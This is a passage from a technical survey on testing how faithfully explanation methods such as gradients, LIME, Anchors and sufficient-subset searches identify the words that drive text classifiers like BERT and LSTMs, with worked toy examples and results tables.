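| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.00 (1) | 0.76 (8) | 0.92 (3) |
| LSTM, LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 (1) | 0.84 (6) | 0.85 (4) |
| LSTM, gradient L2 norm | 0.95 (1) | 0.50 (11) | 0.51 (15) |
| LSTM, random scores | 0.06 (11) | 0.10 (16) | 0.10 (17) |

The best method for one architecture is a poor choice for the other. The gradient norm is almost perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it typically finds one of two planted tokens and ranks the other far down. Gradient × input does well on the LSTM but badly on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this. LIME is the safest of these methods for someone who can't test each architecture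 separately.

Gradient × input probably has low precision on BERT because it gives the planted token a large score with the wrong sign, not because it misses the token. In the single-token test, it ranks the token first in 29% of reviews, but the mean rank is 17, so the average rank in the other reviews must be about 23 or 24. That is close to the bottom of a typical treebank sentence, whereas random scores would put the token near the middle. If so, a developer who sorted the words by absolute value might find the token but would misread which way it pushed the prediction.

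A method that reliably finds one planted token can still miss one of two. On the LSTM, the precision of gradient × input falls from 1.00 to 0.76 when the label depends on a second token. On IMDB it falls from 1.00 to 0.35, and the mean rank rises to 212 because one of the two tokens is often hundreds of places down the list. The gradient norm on BERT does better on these long reviews, where its lowest precision is 0.87.

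The LSTM's result of 0.50 may have another explanation. In the token-in-context test, a classifier that ignored the third token and used only #0 and #1 would still score 100% on the synthetic test set. The gradient norm would then be correct in highlighting only one token. The training data makes this less likely, because a lone #0 or #1 doesn't predict the label there, and LIME's precision of 0.84 suggests that the LSTM does use both tokens. But the two accuracy checks don't rule out this explanation. A test set with only one of the tokens in each review would show whether the LSTM uses both.

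Each result also comes from a single trained classifier. A gap of 0.99 against 0.29 probably reflects a real difference between the methods, but nobody can tell from these numbers whether the methods that scored 0.77 and 0.71 would rank in the opposite order after retraining.

### The effect of the settings

The choice of settings can matter as much as the choice of method. These are the precisions for four versions of integrated gradients on the same BERT classifiers, all with 100 steps:

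| Baseline and output | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask token, logit | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Mask token, probability | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Padding token, logit | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Zero vector, logit | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |

A developer who tested only the single-token shortcut would choose the padding baseline, which is the worst of the four on ordered pairs. Increasing the steps to 1,000 makes little difference, except that the probability version rises from 0.37 to 0.48 on the token in context. The zero baseline gives the same results as gradient × input, so the extra steps along the path don't improve them.

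On BERT, gradient scores computed with the L1 and L2 norms do equally well, but averaging the gradient's coordinates instead lowers single-token precision from 0.99 to 0.41 and worsens the mean rank from 1 to 12. Bastings and colleagues use this to explain why another team, using averaged scores, had found single-token shortcuts in SST-2 only 12% to 13% of the time.

LIME needs enough samples and a suitable replacement token. On BERT, increasing the number of samples from 100 to 1,000 raises single-token precision from 0.89 to 0.97, and increasing it to 3,000 adds only another 0.01. Replacing words with the unknown token gives 0.88 on the token in context, compared with 0.62 for the mask token and 0.63 for deletion. The unknown token probably works better than the mask token because only the unknown token appeared in the classifier's fine-tuning inputs. The mask token did well for BERT in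 Hase and colleagues' comparison of replacement operators, so its performance depends on how it is used.

### Adding and subtracting numbers

Researchers can also know the right answer by replacing the reviews with a problem that has an exact solution. Arras and colleagues did this with the arithmetic tasks on which occlusion passed one test and failed the other.

Each input is a sequence of steps with two slots per step. The two numbers that matter are in the first slot of two randomly chosen steps, and each remaining step has a distracting number in the second slot. An LSTM with a single hidden unit has to output either the sum of the two numbers or the first minus the second. For 0.9 − 0.6, the correct scores are 0.9 and −0.6, and every distractor should score zero. The team trained 50 networks for each task and kept only those that solved it almost exactly.

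On addition, gradient × input, occlusion, contextual decomposition and the LRP rule that gives all relevance to the source unit had correlations above 0.99 with both numbers. Subtraction separated them:

| Method | Correlation with first number (correct: 1) | Correlation with second number (correct: −1) | Share of total score on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, all relevance to the source unit | 0.99 | −0.99 | 99% |
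| Gradient × input | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98% |
| Occlusion | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.26 | −0.50 | 49% |

A network can add two numbers without tracking their order, but subtraction requires tracking it, which the network does with its gates. Arras and colleagues think this is why occlusion and contextual decomposition both fail on subtraction. Occlusion blanks out one number, but the network was trained only on sequences with two, so its output for the altered sequence may have little to do with subtraction. Contextual decomposition probably fails because it uses a linear approximation of the gates.

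Word order matters in reviews too, because "not" changes the meaning of the words after it. But a sentiment classifier is trained on sentences of many lengths and word combinations, so removing a word should disrupt it less than removing a number disrupts the subtraction network. Occlusion's failure on subtraction is therefore a weak reason to reject it for treebank sentences, though it does justify checking occlusion on an order-dependent shortcut before using it. Arras and colleagues describe the tasks as a necessary but not sufficient test, since a method that fails on a network with one hidden unit and an exact answer is hard to trust on a larger one.

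### Joining sentences from different classes

Planted tokens and hidden numbers are unlike the words of a real review. To keep the words natural, an evaluator can instead join positive and negative sentences into one document and check whether the words that an explanation credits for "positive" come from the positive sentences. The right answer is then somewhat less certain.

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, split Yelp reviews into sentences, shuffled them and joined ten at a time. For each joined document, they found the word with the highest score for the predicted class. The method got a point if that word came from a review with the same label. These are the shares of points for two of their five networks:

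| Method | LSTM | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| LIMSSE (on the logit) | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Deleting seven words at a time | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Deleting one word at a time | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Gradient × input (on the logit) | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Gradient norm (on the logit) | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random word | 0.70 | 0.66 |

DeepLIFT passes scores back through the layers as LRP does, but it explains the difference from a baseline input. LIMSSE, a version of LIME introduced by Poerner and colleagues, samples runs of one to six neighbouring words instead of scattered ones. A random word scores about 0.7 because there are only two classes, so a method that scores 0.85 is only halfway from chance to a perfect score.

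Deleting one word does worse than chance on the convolutional network, probably because a joined document often contains several words of praise that can stand in for one another. Deleting seven words at a time removes more of them and does better on both networks.

The gradient norm found single planted tokens in an LSTM 95% of the time, but it did no better than chance here. Poerner and colleagues attribute this to its inability to distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. This matters more in a joined document, which has strong words on both sides, than in a review with a planted shortcut, where one source of evidence outweighs the rest. Bastings and colleagues got very similar results when their shortcuts always contradicted the original label, but a shortcut that decides the label every time leaves the opposing words little influence. The gradient norm is therefore a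 poor choice for mixed reviews on networks like these, though Poerner and colleagues did not test BERT.

Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, applied the idea to SST-2 with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Each of their "mosaics" has two sentences from the class to be explained and two from the other class, in random order with separator tokens between them. They used only sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly on their own, so that it had presumably found some evidence in each. Their measure counts all the scores instead of just the top word:

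TextFocus = (positive scores in target-class sentences + negative scores in the others) / all scores

The team takes the absolute value of each negative score and divides each sentence's total by its length. A method that ignores class when distributing its scores gets about 0.5. Integrated gradients got 0.51 when the team replaced the trained classifier with a random one.

Over 1,746 SST-2 mosaics, integrated gradients with an unknown-token baseline averaged 0.918 and LIME 0.902. On joined pairs of IMDB reviews, LIME averaged 0.852 and integrated gradients 0.830. The other four methods stayed near 0.5. Two of them, gradient × input and the averaged gradient, had also done badly on BERT in the planted-token test, so their poor results there are less likely to come from something peculiar to artificial tokens.

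TextFocus puts methods whose scores have no sign at a disadvantage. If every score is positive, the negative terms disappear, and the result is the share of the total score that falls on the target sentences. The gradient norm would therefore get about 0.5 whenever the classifier is equally sensitive to both classes of sentence, although on BERT it located planted tokens better than any other method. TextFocus is also lenient because it gives full credit for a positive score on any word in a target sentence, even "the".

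Real reviews can mix praise and criticism, and a faithful explanation loses credit for scoring a complaint in a positive review as negative. Poerner and colleagues therefore consider the absolute results unreliable but think comparisons between methods are still valid. That seems reasonable as long as the methods explain the same class of the same classifier, since mixed reviews then affect them all.

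### Testing with nothing to find

All of these tests reward a method for finding evidence that exists, but they don't show what it highlights when the classifier has learned nothing. To test this, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained classifiers on sequences of 20 tokens, such as random mixtures of full stops and commas. They assigned the labels at random, so neither the tokens nor their positions were related to the label. As expected, BERT and ModernBERT, a newer and slightly larger model, performed at around chance level in ten training runs each.

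If a method has no position bias of its own, its top-scored token should appear equally often in all 20 positions. Kamp and colleagues measured the distance from this even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. On BERT, the distance across the three datasets was 0.39 to 0.53 for the plain gradient and 0.11 to 0.37 for five other methods, including LIME and integrated gradients. On ModernBERT, the gradient was strongly biased toward the first token in the mixtures of full stops and commas.

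The same calculation with token types instead of positions showed lexical preferences, such as for full stops over commas. The newer ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT on two of the three datasets, but its average lexical bias was higher on all three.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did not reveal any of this. Kamp and colleagues computed both on one of the datasets, and the averages were close to zero for every method because the classifier's output hardly changed whichever tokens they removed. Averages this close to zero are a useful sign that a classifier may have nothing to explain, but they don't show which method has the strongest preferences.

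The preferences are not necessarily a bias of the method, however. A network trained on random labels is still slightly and arbitrarily sensitive to its inputs, and a gradient that is largest at the first token may correctly reflect that sensitivity. Averaging over ten runs does not remove a sensitivity that all of them inherited from the same pre-trained model. Kamp and colleagues reply that at least some of the methods must add a bias, because they disagree about the same network. But correct methods can also disagree, as leave-one-out and Shapley values do about "not dreadful".

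Whatever the source, the practical risk is that a reader will assume a highlighted word carries information about the label. The preference for early tokens may help explain why the Llama model's gradient scores in the ICE experiments were highest for an opening "a", although that was a different kind of network.

The team also trained the same two models on a task with a real signal, recognising statements about causes, using texts made of three sentences in every possible order. The models reached an F1 score above 0.98. BERT's explanations gave slightly more weight to the last sentence. Most of the distances were much smaller than before, but distances across three sentence positions are not directly comparable with those across 20 token positions. These position preferences probably matter most for reviews in which the classifier finds little evidence either way, such as a neutral plot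 summary.

### From planted tokens to natural words

A planted token is easier to identify than almost any natural word. It always determines the label, has no other meaning, and overrides everything else in the review. "Funny" usually counts in favour of a film, but less so after "not" or in "unintentionally funny", and it shares its influence with the words around it. Many treebank predictions depend on several such words, and there is no single correct ranking to compare against. Since gradient × input could go from perfect to mediocre when the shortcut grew from one token to two, high precision on planted tokens is weak evidence of how well a method ranks natural words.

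A poor result is more informative than a good one. If a method cannot find a token that decides every label, nobody should rely on it to find a director's name that changes a few predictions, at least with the same architecture and settings.

The position of the planted word can also make a method look more faithful than it is. *Assessing the Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2022), an Oxford master's thesis, gave treebank reviews random labels and added the matching word, "positive" or "negative", to the end of each. It found that a model's architecture affected the quality of the explanations more than its size, which had little effect. This fits the contrast between BERT and the LSTM. But because the planted word was always last, a method that gives high scores to the end of any text would look faithful even if it didn't respond to the word itself. Bastings and colleagues avoided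 this problem by planting words at random positions.

Like ROAR, planting words tests explanation methods on a newly trained classifier instead of the one that needs explaining. A developer can plant each type of shortcut they suspect, ideally over several training runs, and then apply the most successful explanation method and settings to the real classifier. An auditor who has only the finished classifier cannot plant anything in it, but can join sentences from different classes, which needs no retraining.

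## Finding sufficient subsets of words and checking them

An evaluator can test whether a subset of words is sufficient using only a trained classifier and a single review, without planting anything in the data. Sufficiency is defined only once the evaluator specifies how the other words may change. If any permitted change to those words alters the prediction, the subset is not sufficient.

*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) sorts existing methods by how they treat the words outside the subset. Some replace those words with a fixed stand-in, such as a mask token. Others replace them at random and require the prediction to hold with high probability. The strictest require the prediction to hold for every value those words can take within a stated region.

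Adding one word to the toy classifier shows how much the answer matters. Suppose "funny" adds 1.5 to the logit, while "not" and "dreadful" keep their old effects of −1 and −2, plus 4 when both are present. The review "funny, not dreadful" has eight possible versions, and the classifier labels a version positive if its logit is above 0:

| Words kept | Logit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "funny", "not", "dreadful" | 2.5 | Positive |
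| "funny", "not" | 0.5 | Positive |
| "not", "dreadful" | 1 | Positive |
| "funny", "dreadful" | −0.5 | Negative |
| "funny" | 1.5 | Positive |
| "not" | −1 | Negative |
| "dreadful" | −2 | Negative |
| None | 0 | Negative |

If all other words are masked, "funny" is sufficient by itself, and so is the pair {"not", "dreadful"}. If each of the other words is masked with probability ½, keeping "funny" preserves the prediction only three times out of four, because "dreadful" sometimes remains without "not". If the prediction has to hold for every combination of the other words, no single word is sufficient, and the smallest sufficient subsets are {"funny", "not"} and {"not", "dreadful"}.

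Under masking, adding a word to a sufficient subset can make it insufficient. For example, "funny" is sufficient on its own but not together with "dreadful". This cannot happen when the prediction has to hold for every allowed change to the other words, because keeping another word only rules out some of those changes.

### Masking the other words

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, call a subset S sufficient if the classifier's score for it, with everything else masked, reaches a threshold τ:

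f(x_S) ≥ τ

Their method, sufficient input subsets, finds such subsets by backward selection:

1. Mask each remaining word in turn, and permanently mask the one whose loss leaves the score highest. Repeat until every word is masked.
2. Restore the words in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the score reaches τ. The restored words form a subset.
3. Mask that subset in the full review and search the remaining words in the same way. Stop when they no longer reach τ by themselves.

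If a subset of words is sufficient when its logit is above 0, the search on "funny, not dreadful" masks "funny" first, because the logit stays at 1 without it. It masks "dreadful" next and "not" last. Restoring "not" gives a logit of −1, and adding "dreadful" raises it to 1, so the search returns "not" and "dreadful". It then finds that the remaining word, "funny", is also sufficient by itself.

The search returned a two-word subset even though one word would have been enough. Carter and colleagues prove that no single word can be dropped from a subset the method returns, but a smaller subset may still exist, and it may still be possible to drop two words at once. In exchange for this weaker guarantee, one full pass over a 20-word sentence takes 210 runs of the classifier, whereas testing every subset would take about a million. The pass continues until every word is masked because the score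 can fall below the threshold and then recover, so stopping early could miss a smaller subset.

The method masks a word by replacing its embedding with the average embedding, which changed predictions less than replacing it with zeros did. If a fully masked review already reaches the threshold, the method returns nothing, because no particular word is responsible for the prediction.

For text, the team tested the method on beer reviews, using networks that score aspects such as aroma. One long review contained three separate subsets of words, each enough for a positive aroma score of at least 0.85. Having several such subsets may be more common in a long, detailed description of a beer than in one sentence about a film.

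Masking removes the evidence against a prediction along with the evidence for it. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020), in *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*, object that praise will seem sufficient once every complaint is gone. Suppose a review contains three compliments that add 1 each to the positive score and a complaint that subtracts 1.5. Any one compliment is sufficient when everything else is masked, but two are needed if the complaint is left in. Their method, for convolutional networks, uses layer-wise relevance propagation to separate the phrases that support the prediction from those that oppose it, then removes only supporting phrases.

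This seems the better test for a mixed review, where readers usually want to know why the praise outweighed the criticism. But it relies on an attribution method to decide which phrases count as opposing, so an attribution error can produce a wrong subset.

### Replacing the other words at random

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, describe an explanation as a rule: if these words are present, the classifier will almost always make this prediction. The precision of a rule A is the share of altered reviews containing its words that get the original prediction:

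precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that z contains the words in A )

In this notation, x is the original review and z is a randomly altered version of it. A rule needs a precision of at least 0.95 to count as an anchor. Among the rules that qualify, the method searches for the one with the highest coverage, which is the probability that z contains the rule's words when any word in the review can be altered. Shorter rules usually have higher coverage. For "This movie is not bad", the anchor consists of "not" and "bad".

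The search starts from an empty rule and adds one word at a time. At each step it keeps the ten most precise candidates and extends each by another word. At the end it returns the anchor with the highest coverage. It estimates precision by running the classifier on altered reviews. To limit the number of runs, it draws more samples for candidates whose ranking is still in doubt, until the confidence intervals are narrow enough to choose between them. Ribeiro and colleagues report that an explanation takes from a few seconds to a few minutes.

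At a true precision of 0.95, one altered review in 20 still gets a different prediction. The precision estimate can also be wrong. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) tested Anchors on credit records and found that it missed its precision target of 0.9 on 14 of 100 inputs, even though its settings allowed for an error rate of only 10%.

The results also depend on which version of Anchors the evaluator runs. In the 2018 paper, Anchors replaces words with similar ones of the same part of speech. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) reports that the released code, by default, replaces each word outside the rule with an unknown token with probability ½. The code also looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the highest coverage. A published anchor is therefore hard to interpret without the replacement setting.

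Lopardo and colleagues analysed this default mathematically for classifiers that weight word counts by how rare each word is in the dataset. An exhaustive version of the search never selects a word that the classifier ignores. But the search can leave out a word that the classifier needs if that word appears often enough in the review. Suppose a classifier predicts "positive" only when both "great" and "funny" are present, and a review contains "great" once and "funny" five times. All five copies of "funny" disappear in only 1 of 32 altered reviews, so "great" alone has a precision of 0.97 and qualifies as an anchor. This much repetition is rare in Treebank sentences but not in IMDB reviews.

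When a review is near the classifier's decision boundary, almost any change can alter the prediction, so the rule has to include most of the words. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be more informative in such cases, because a rule that repeats most of the review shows little except that the decision was close.

### Proving that the prediction holds

Random samples can miss the one change that matters. La Malfa and colleagues therefore require proof. They call a subset E robust if the classifier M gives the same prediction for every allowed change to the other words:

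M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ in B_E(x)

B_E(x) is the set of inputs in which the words in E keep their original embeddings and every other word's embedding can take any value in a region around its original. An optimal robust explanation is the robust subset with the lowest total cost. If every word has the same cost, this is the robust subset with the fewest words.

The simplest region is a ball, which contains every point within a fixed distance of the word's embedding. The team mostly used a k-nearest-neighbour box instead, which is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the k words closest to that word in the embedding space. If embeddings had two dimensions and the neighbours of "dreadful" were at (−3, 1), (−2, 2) and (−1, 0), the box would run from −3 to −1 in the first dimension and from 0 to 2 in the second. k is easier to reason about than a distance because it is a number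 of words.

The box also contains points that are not words, such as the corner (−1, 2). A proof for the whole box must cover these points too, so it is sometimes impossible even when every real substitution would be harmless.

The box contains infinitely many points, so testing them one by one is impossible. The team instead uses verifiers, programs that analyse the network's equations and either prove that the prediction is constant over the box or return a counterexample. Two algorithms use these results to find the smallest robust subset of words.

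The hitting-set algorithm builds the subset from counterexamples. Each counterexample changes certain words, and a robust subset has to include at least one of them, because otherwise the same counterexample would still be allowed. The algorithm repeatedly finds the smallest set that includes a word from every counterexample so far and checks it with the verifier.

Suppose the input is "funny, not dreadful" and each word outside the subset may either stay or become neutral. The algorithm first proposes an empty subset. The verifier finds that neutralising "not" alone turns the prediction negative, so the subset must include "not". The algorithm then proposes "not" by itself. The verifier finds that neutralising both "funny" and "dreadful" also turns the prediction negative, so the subset also needs one of those words. The algorithm proposes "not" and "dreadful", which the verifier confirms.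 No smaller subset is sufficient, because the two counterexamples together require "not" and at least one other word.

The other algorithm looks for a maximum universal subset, the largest set of words that can all vary at once without changing the prediction. The remaining words are the explanation. The algorithm tries adding each word to the set that varies, checks the result with the verifier and abandons any branch that cannot lead to a larger set than the largest found so far. In the toy example, "funny" can vary alone, but "funny" and "dreadful" cannot vary together, so two words have to stay fixed.

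Which algorithm is faster depends on the input. For the sentence about a film "not nearly as dreadful as expected", the universal-subset search took 0.4 seconds and the plain hitting-set search took 115 seconds. Adding quick searches for counterexamples that change only a few words cut the hitting-set time to 10 seconds, because these counterexamples leave fewer choices open. On one tweet, the improved hitting-set search took 159 seconds and the universal-subset search took 931 seconds.

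### The size of the region

If the region has zero size, nothing can change, so the empty subset is robust. As the region grows, more words have to stay fixed. In La Malfa and colleagues' example, "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest robust subset is already the whole phrase for a ball of radius 0.1.

A subset must include every word if and only if changing any single word within its region can reverse the prediction. Even "of" must then stay, because a large enough region around it includes points that the network treats as strongly negative. The result is correct, but readers can't learn from it which words mattered more. Earlier methods of this type allowed unlimited changes, so the team expected them to return the full text for most reviews.

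Larger regions also take longer to verify. With the universal-subset search, the reported time rises from 8 ± 8 seconds at a radius of 0.01 to 2,540 ± 2,539 seconds at 0.1. These wide spreads suggest that some inputs took about a second and others more than an hour.

An evaluator should report the subset's length at several region sizes, because a two-word subset that is sufficient only within a tiny region could be weaker evidence than a six-word subset that is sufficient within a large one.

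### Are Anchors robust?

La Malfa and colleagues checked whether the words Anchors selects also pass the stricter robustness test. They chose 40 texts from each dataset, half positive and half negative, and deliberately included strongly worded reviews, double negatives and mixed sentiment. Anchors sampled substitute words from a language model, and the robustness test used boxes with 15 neighbours for the fully connected networks and 25 for the convolutional networks.

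| Network and dataset | Classifier's accuracy | Anchors' average precision | Share of anchors that were robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, treebank | 0.89 | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Convolutional, treebank | 0.89 | 0.995 | 0% |
| Fully connected, Twitter | 0.82 | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional, Twitter | 0.77 | 0.971 | 5.4% |

If all 40 treebank texts were included in the comparison, 12.5% is five sentences. The two kinds of network cannot be compared fairly, because the convolutional ones were tested with larger boxes. For both kinds, though, average precision was above 0.99 while almost no anchors were robust.

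The two results are compatible because precision is an average over sampled texts, while robustness fails if there is a single counterexample anywhere in the box. La Malfa and colleagues expected precise anchors to be fairly robust because the boxes cover much less than the range of substitutes that Anchors can draw. But Anchors draws only real words, and some of the counterexamples may lie at points that don't correspond to any word. The figures therefore show that anchors are fragile in the embedding space, but not that choosing different words could reverse 87.5% of the predictions.

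The team acknowledges that Anchors was never presented as giving this guarantee. A rule with a precision of 0.99 is still useful to someone who wants to know how a classifier usually behaves on similar reviews, but it is not enough if an opponent will search for an exception.

The evaluator can also repair an anchor that fails by using the algorithm to find the smallest robust subset that includes all the anchor's words. In the toy example, "funny" would qualify as an anchor at a precision threshold of 0.7. Adding "not" makes it hold for every combination, whereas adding "dreadful" does not. The repaired subset can be longer than the best subset found without requiring the anchor's words.

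The opposite condition, which forbids certain words, is the basis of the bias test for proper names.

### Several subsets for one review

A review often has more than one minimal sufficient subset, because either of two words can lead to the same prediction. Camburu and colleagues illustrate this with a rule-based model that scores only the taste of a beer. For "Tastes good, refreshing", the model returns 0.6, and "good" and "refreshing" are each worth 0.6. So {"tastes", "good"} and {"tastes", "refreshing"} are both minimal sufficient subsets.

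Many methods return only one subset, so a reader may wrongly conclude that words outside it don't affect the prediction. Carter's method can return several subsets, but they cannot share words. Once it has put "tastes" in one subset, it cannot use the word again, so it misses the other subset that contains "tastes".

Removing words can also make a subset pass as sufficient even though the model did not base its original prediction on it. The same model assigns each opinion to the nearest aspect. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", it uses the first "amazing" for taste. If a test blanks out that word, the second "amazing" becomes the nearest opinion to "tastes" and produces the same score. "Tastes" and the second "amazing" therefore pass as sufficient, although the model assigned that "amazing" to smell in the full review. Shapley values are more accurate here, giving 0.42 to the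 first "amazing" and 0.08 to the second.

In another case, the subset is right but the Shapley values are misleading. A model that scores only smell returns −0.3 for "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", because of "peculiar". The minimal sufficient subset is "peculiar" and "smell". The Shapley values are 0.26 for "tastes" and −0.13 for "peculiar", so "tastes" seems twice as important even though the model doesn't score taste. This happens because the Shapley average includes versions of the text without "tastes", where the model applies "horrible" to the smell. Camburu and colleagues recommend looking at both kinds of explanation, since each can provide information missing from the other.

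Watson and colleagues show how the two are related mathematically. They define two probabilities for a set of words c and a prediction y, over a chosen distribution of altered reviews z:

probability of sufficiency = P( f(z) = y, given that z contains c )

probability of necessity = P( z contains c, given that f(z) = y )

The probability of sufficiency is the same as Anchors' precision. A word's Shapley value is the average amount by which the word raises this probability when it joins a random set of the other words. In "funny, not dreadful", "dreadful" again has a Shapley value of 0 because its effects cancel, even though it belongs to the minimal sufficient subset that Carter's search finds first.

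The probability of necessity shows how many of the positive versions a subset leaves out. Suppose the eight versions of the toy review are equally likely, and four are positive. The pair "funny" and "not" has a probability of sufficiency of 1, but it appears in only two of those four, so its probability of necessity is 0.5. Adding "not" and "dreadful" as a second pair raises the combined necessity to 0.75, because the two pairs cover every positive version except "funny" alone.

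Watson and colleagues built LENS (local explanations via necessity and sufficiency) on these definitions. It tests every subset of words and returns all the minimal subsets that reach a chosen level of sufficiency. They tried it on an LSTM trained on IMDB and inspected only texts of ten words or fewer, which have at most 1,024 subsets.

In one of their two examples, the LSTM wrongly labelled "read book forget movie" positive. The LSTM also labels the unknown token positive by itself, so replacing words with that token would have made every subset look sufficient. The team used the word "plate" instead. LENS then found that "read", "forget" and "movie" were sufficient together, and that changing any one of them to "plate" made the prediction negative. Anchors gave a two-word rule with a precision of 0.94.

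The other example was "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched", which the LSTM correctly labelled negative. Either "choose" or "even" was enough for a negative prediction when all the other words were replaced with unknown tokens. Yet replacing only "paul" in the full text made the prediction positive, with both words still present. As with "funny" and "dreadful", but now in a trained network, a subset that is sufficient by itself stops being sufficient when other words are restored. This probably also explains why Anchors needed six of the words, since it tests many mixtures of kept and replaced words. Two hand-picked examples do not show how common this is.

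Watson and colleagues also found that the best LENS subset was more sufficient than the same number of top-ranked Shapley features on credit records and spam emails. LENS selects subsets for their sufficiency, so the result is little evidence of whether the Shapley values were wrong.

### Training a classifier to name its own subset

Searching for a subset after every prediction takes time, and most of the altered reviews are unlike the training data. Bassan and colleagues address both problems by training the classifier to output a sufficient subset along with its prediction. An extra output gives each word a score between 0 and 1, and the words above 0.5 form the subset. During training, the network reads the review a second time with the other words replaced. Training then minimises three terms together:

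total loss = prediction error + λ × (error in keeping the prediction from the subset) + ξ × (size of the subset)

The weight ξ controls the trade-off. Raising it produces smaller subsets that preserve the prediction less often.

The team trained BERT this way on IMDB, once with mask tokens and once with random words as replacements. For comparison, they ran Anchors and Carter's method on an ordinary BERT classifier. The last two columns give the share of reviews for which the subset preserved the prediction:

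| Method | Words in the subset | Seconds per review | Holds with mask tokens | Holds with random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors, default | 1.1% | 22.4 | 39.6% | 89.1% |
| Anchors, similar words | 1.2% | 19.7 | 23.4% | 89.1% |
| Carter's method | 22.6% | 14.9 | 97.9% | 89.0% |
| Trained with mask tokens | 29.0% | about 0.001 | 98.1% | Not reported |
| Trained with random words | 49.7% | about 0.001 | Not reported | 95.7% |

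Anchors also exceeded a ten-minute limit on 20% of the reviews with its default setting and on 12% with similar words.

Anchors and Carter's method are equally reliable when random words replace the rest of the review, but they differ by almost 60 percentage points when mask tokens do. With mask tokens, Anchors preserves the prediction only 39.6% of the time. An empty subset would preserve it for about half of a balanced dataset, because a fully masked review should get much the same label every time. A rule of two or three words from a 200-word review is little evidence of how BERT responds when almost all the other words are masked.

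With mask tokens, the trained classifier and Carter's method are about equally reliable, and Carter's subsets are smaller. The trained classifier's main advantage is that it is more than 10,000 times faster. The subsets trained with random words hold more often than those from either search, but they contain about half the review. In image experiments, Bassan and colleagues found that subsets also settled at 50% of the input when ξ was close to zero, because training hardly changed the scores from their random starting values. Something similar may have happened on IMDB, where the subsets average 49.7% of the review. Comparing them with random halves of the same reviews would show whether it did.

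Like masked training, the method doesn't help an auditor who has a finished classifier, and it lowered accuracy by about 0.9 points. Because the same network selects the words and then classifies the review from them, it could also learn to signal a positive review by keeping certain neutral words. The subset would then always preserve the prediction without containing the evidence that led to it. Checking the subsets on a separately trained classifier would reveal this signaling.

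### How far the guarantees reach

The proofs of La Malfa and colleagues cover small networks. Their treebank classifiers had between 1,300 and 10,000 parameters, compared with about 110 million in BERT. They used five-number word embeddings and read at most 50 words. According to Bassan and colleagues, researchers as of 2025 usually computed subsets proven sufficient for decision trees, linear models and small neural networks. Their training method has a version for the strictest kind of sufficiency, but they tested that version only on images, and it searches for counterexamples instead of proving that none exist. For BERT, they measured how often subsets were sufficient but offered no proof.

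Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient subset for a neural network is NP-complete even when a fixed stand-in replaces the other words, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Finding the smallest robust subset is harder still, because even checking one candidate is difficult. They also prove that finding a subset guaranteed to be close to the smallest size is intractable. These are worst-case results, and individual sentences can be much easier.

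Treebank sentences are short enough to check every subset when the left-out words are masked. A 20-word sentence has about a million subsets, so an evaluator can run BERT on all of them and find the smallest sufficient one with certainty, though the result holds only for masking. The number of versions to check grows much faster when real words are used as substitutes. If a subset leaves out three words, and each can stay the same or be replaced by any of ten others, there are 11³ = 1,331 versions. With 15 words left out, there are about 4 × 10^15.

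Sampling is the practical alternative for a transformer. If 300 random replacements of the words outside the subset all leave the prediction unchanged, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such replacements would change it. This bound applies only to the distribution the replacements were drawn from, and sampling can miss rare combinations that change the prediction. The evaluator should also search for a counterexample by changing the words outside the subset, one or two at a time, to push the prediction towards the opposite class. Finding one proves that the subset is insufficient, but one may still exist if the search fails.

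## Testing explanations with counterfactual edits

A counterfactual edit is a slightly altered version of a review that usually has the opposite sentiment. If a classifier labels one version positive and the other negative, the words that differ must have caused the change, so an explanation of the original review should rank those words near the top. A good edit reads like ordinary prose, which makes it less likely that the label changed because the sentence was damaged.

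### The procedure

The test has five steps:

1. Collect pairs of reviews that differ by a small edit.
2. Ask people whether each edited review reads naturally and has the intended label.
3. Run the classifier on both versions, recording the logits and whether the prediction flips.
4. Compute the attribution and find the rank and sign of each edited word.
5. Compare these with the ranks and signs of the same number of randomly chosen words from the review.

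If an edit changes k of a review's n words, the evaluator can use precision at k, as in the planted-token test, treating the edited words as the ones to find. Random scores give a precision of k/n on average, which is 10% when an edit changes two words in a 20-word sentence. The evaluator can also check the signs of the scores. If replacing a word turns a positive prediction negative, the old word will usually have a positive score for the positive class and the new word a negative one.

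The evaluator should explain both the original and the edited sentence, because a substitution removes one word and adds another. In the toy classifier, "funny" adds 1.5 to the logit, "dreadful" alone subtracts 2, and a neutral word such as "plain" adds nothing. Changing "funny, plain" to "funny, dreadful" lowers the logit from 1.5 to −0.5 and flips the prediction. An explanation of the original can correctly give "plain" a score of zero, so the evaluator needs the explanation of the edited sentence to check that "dreadful" has a strongly negative score.

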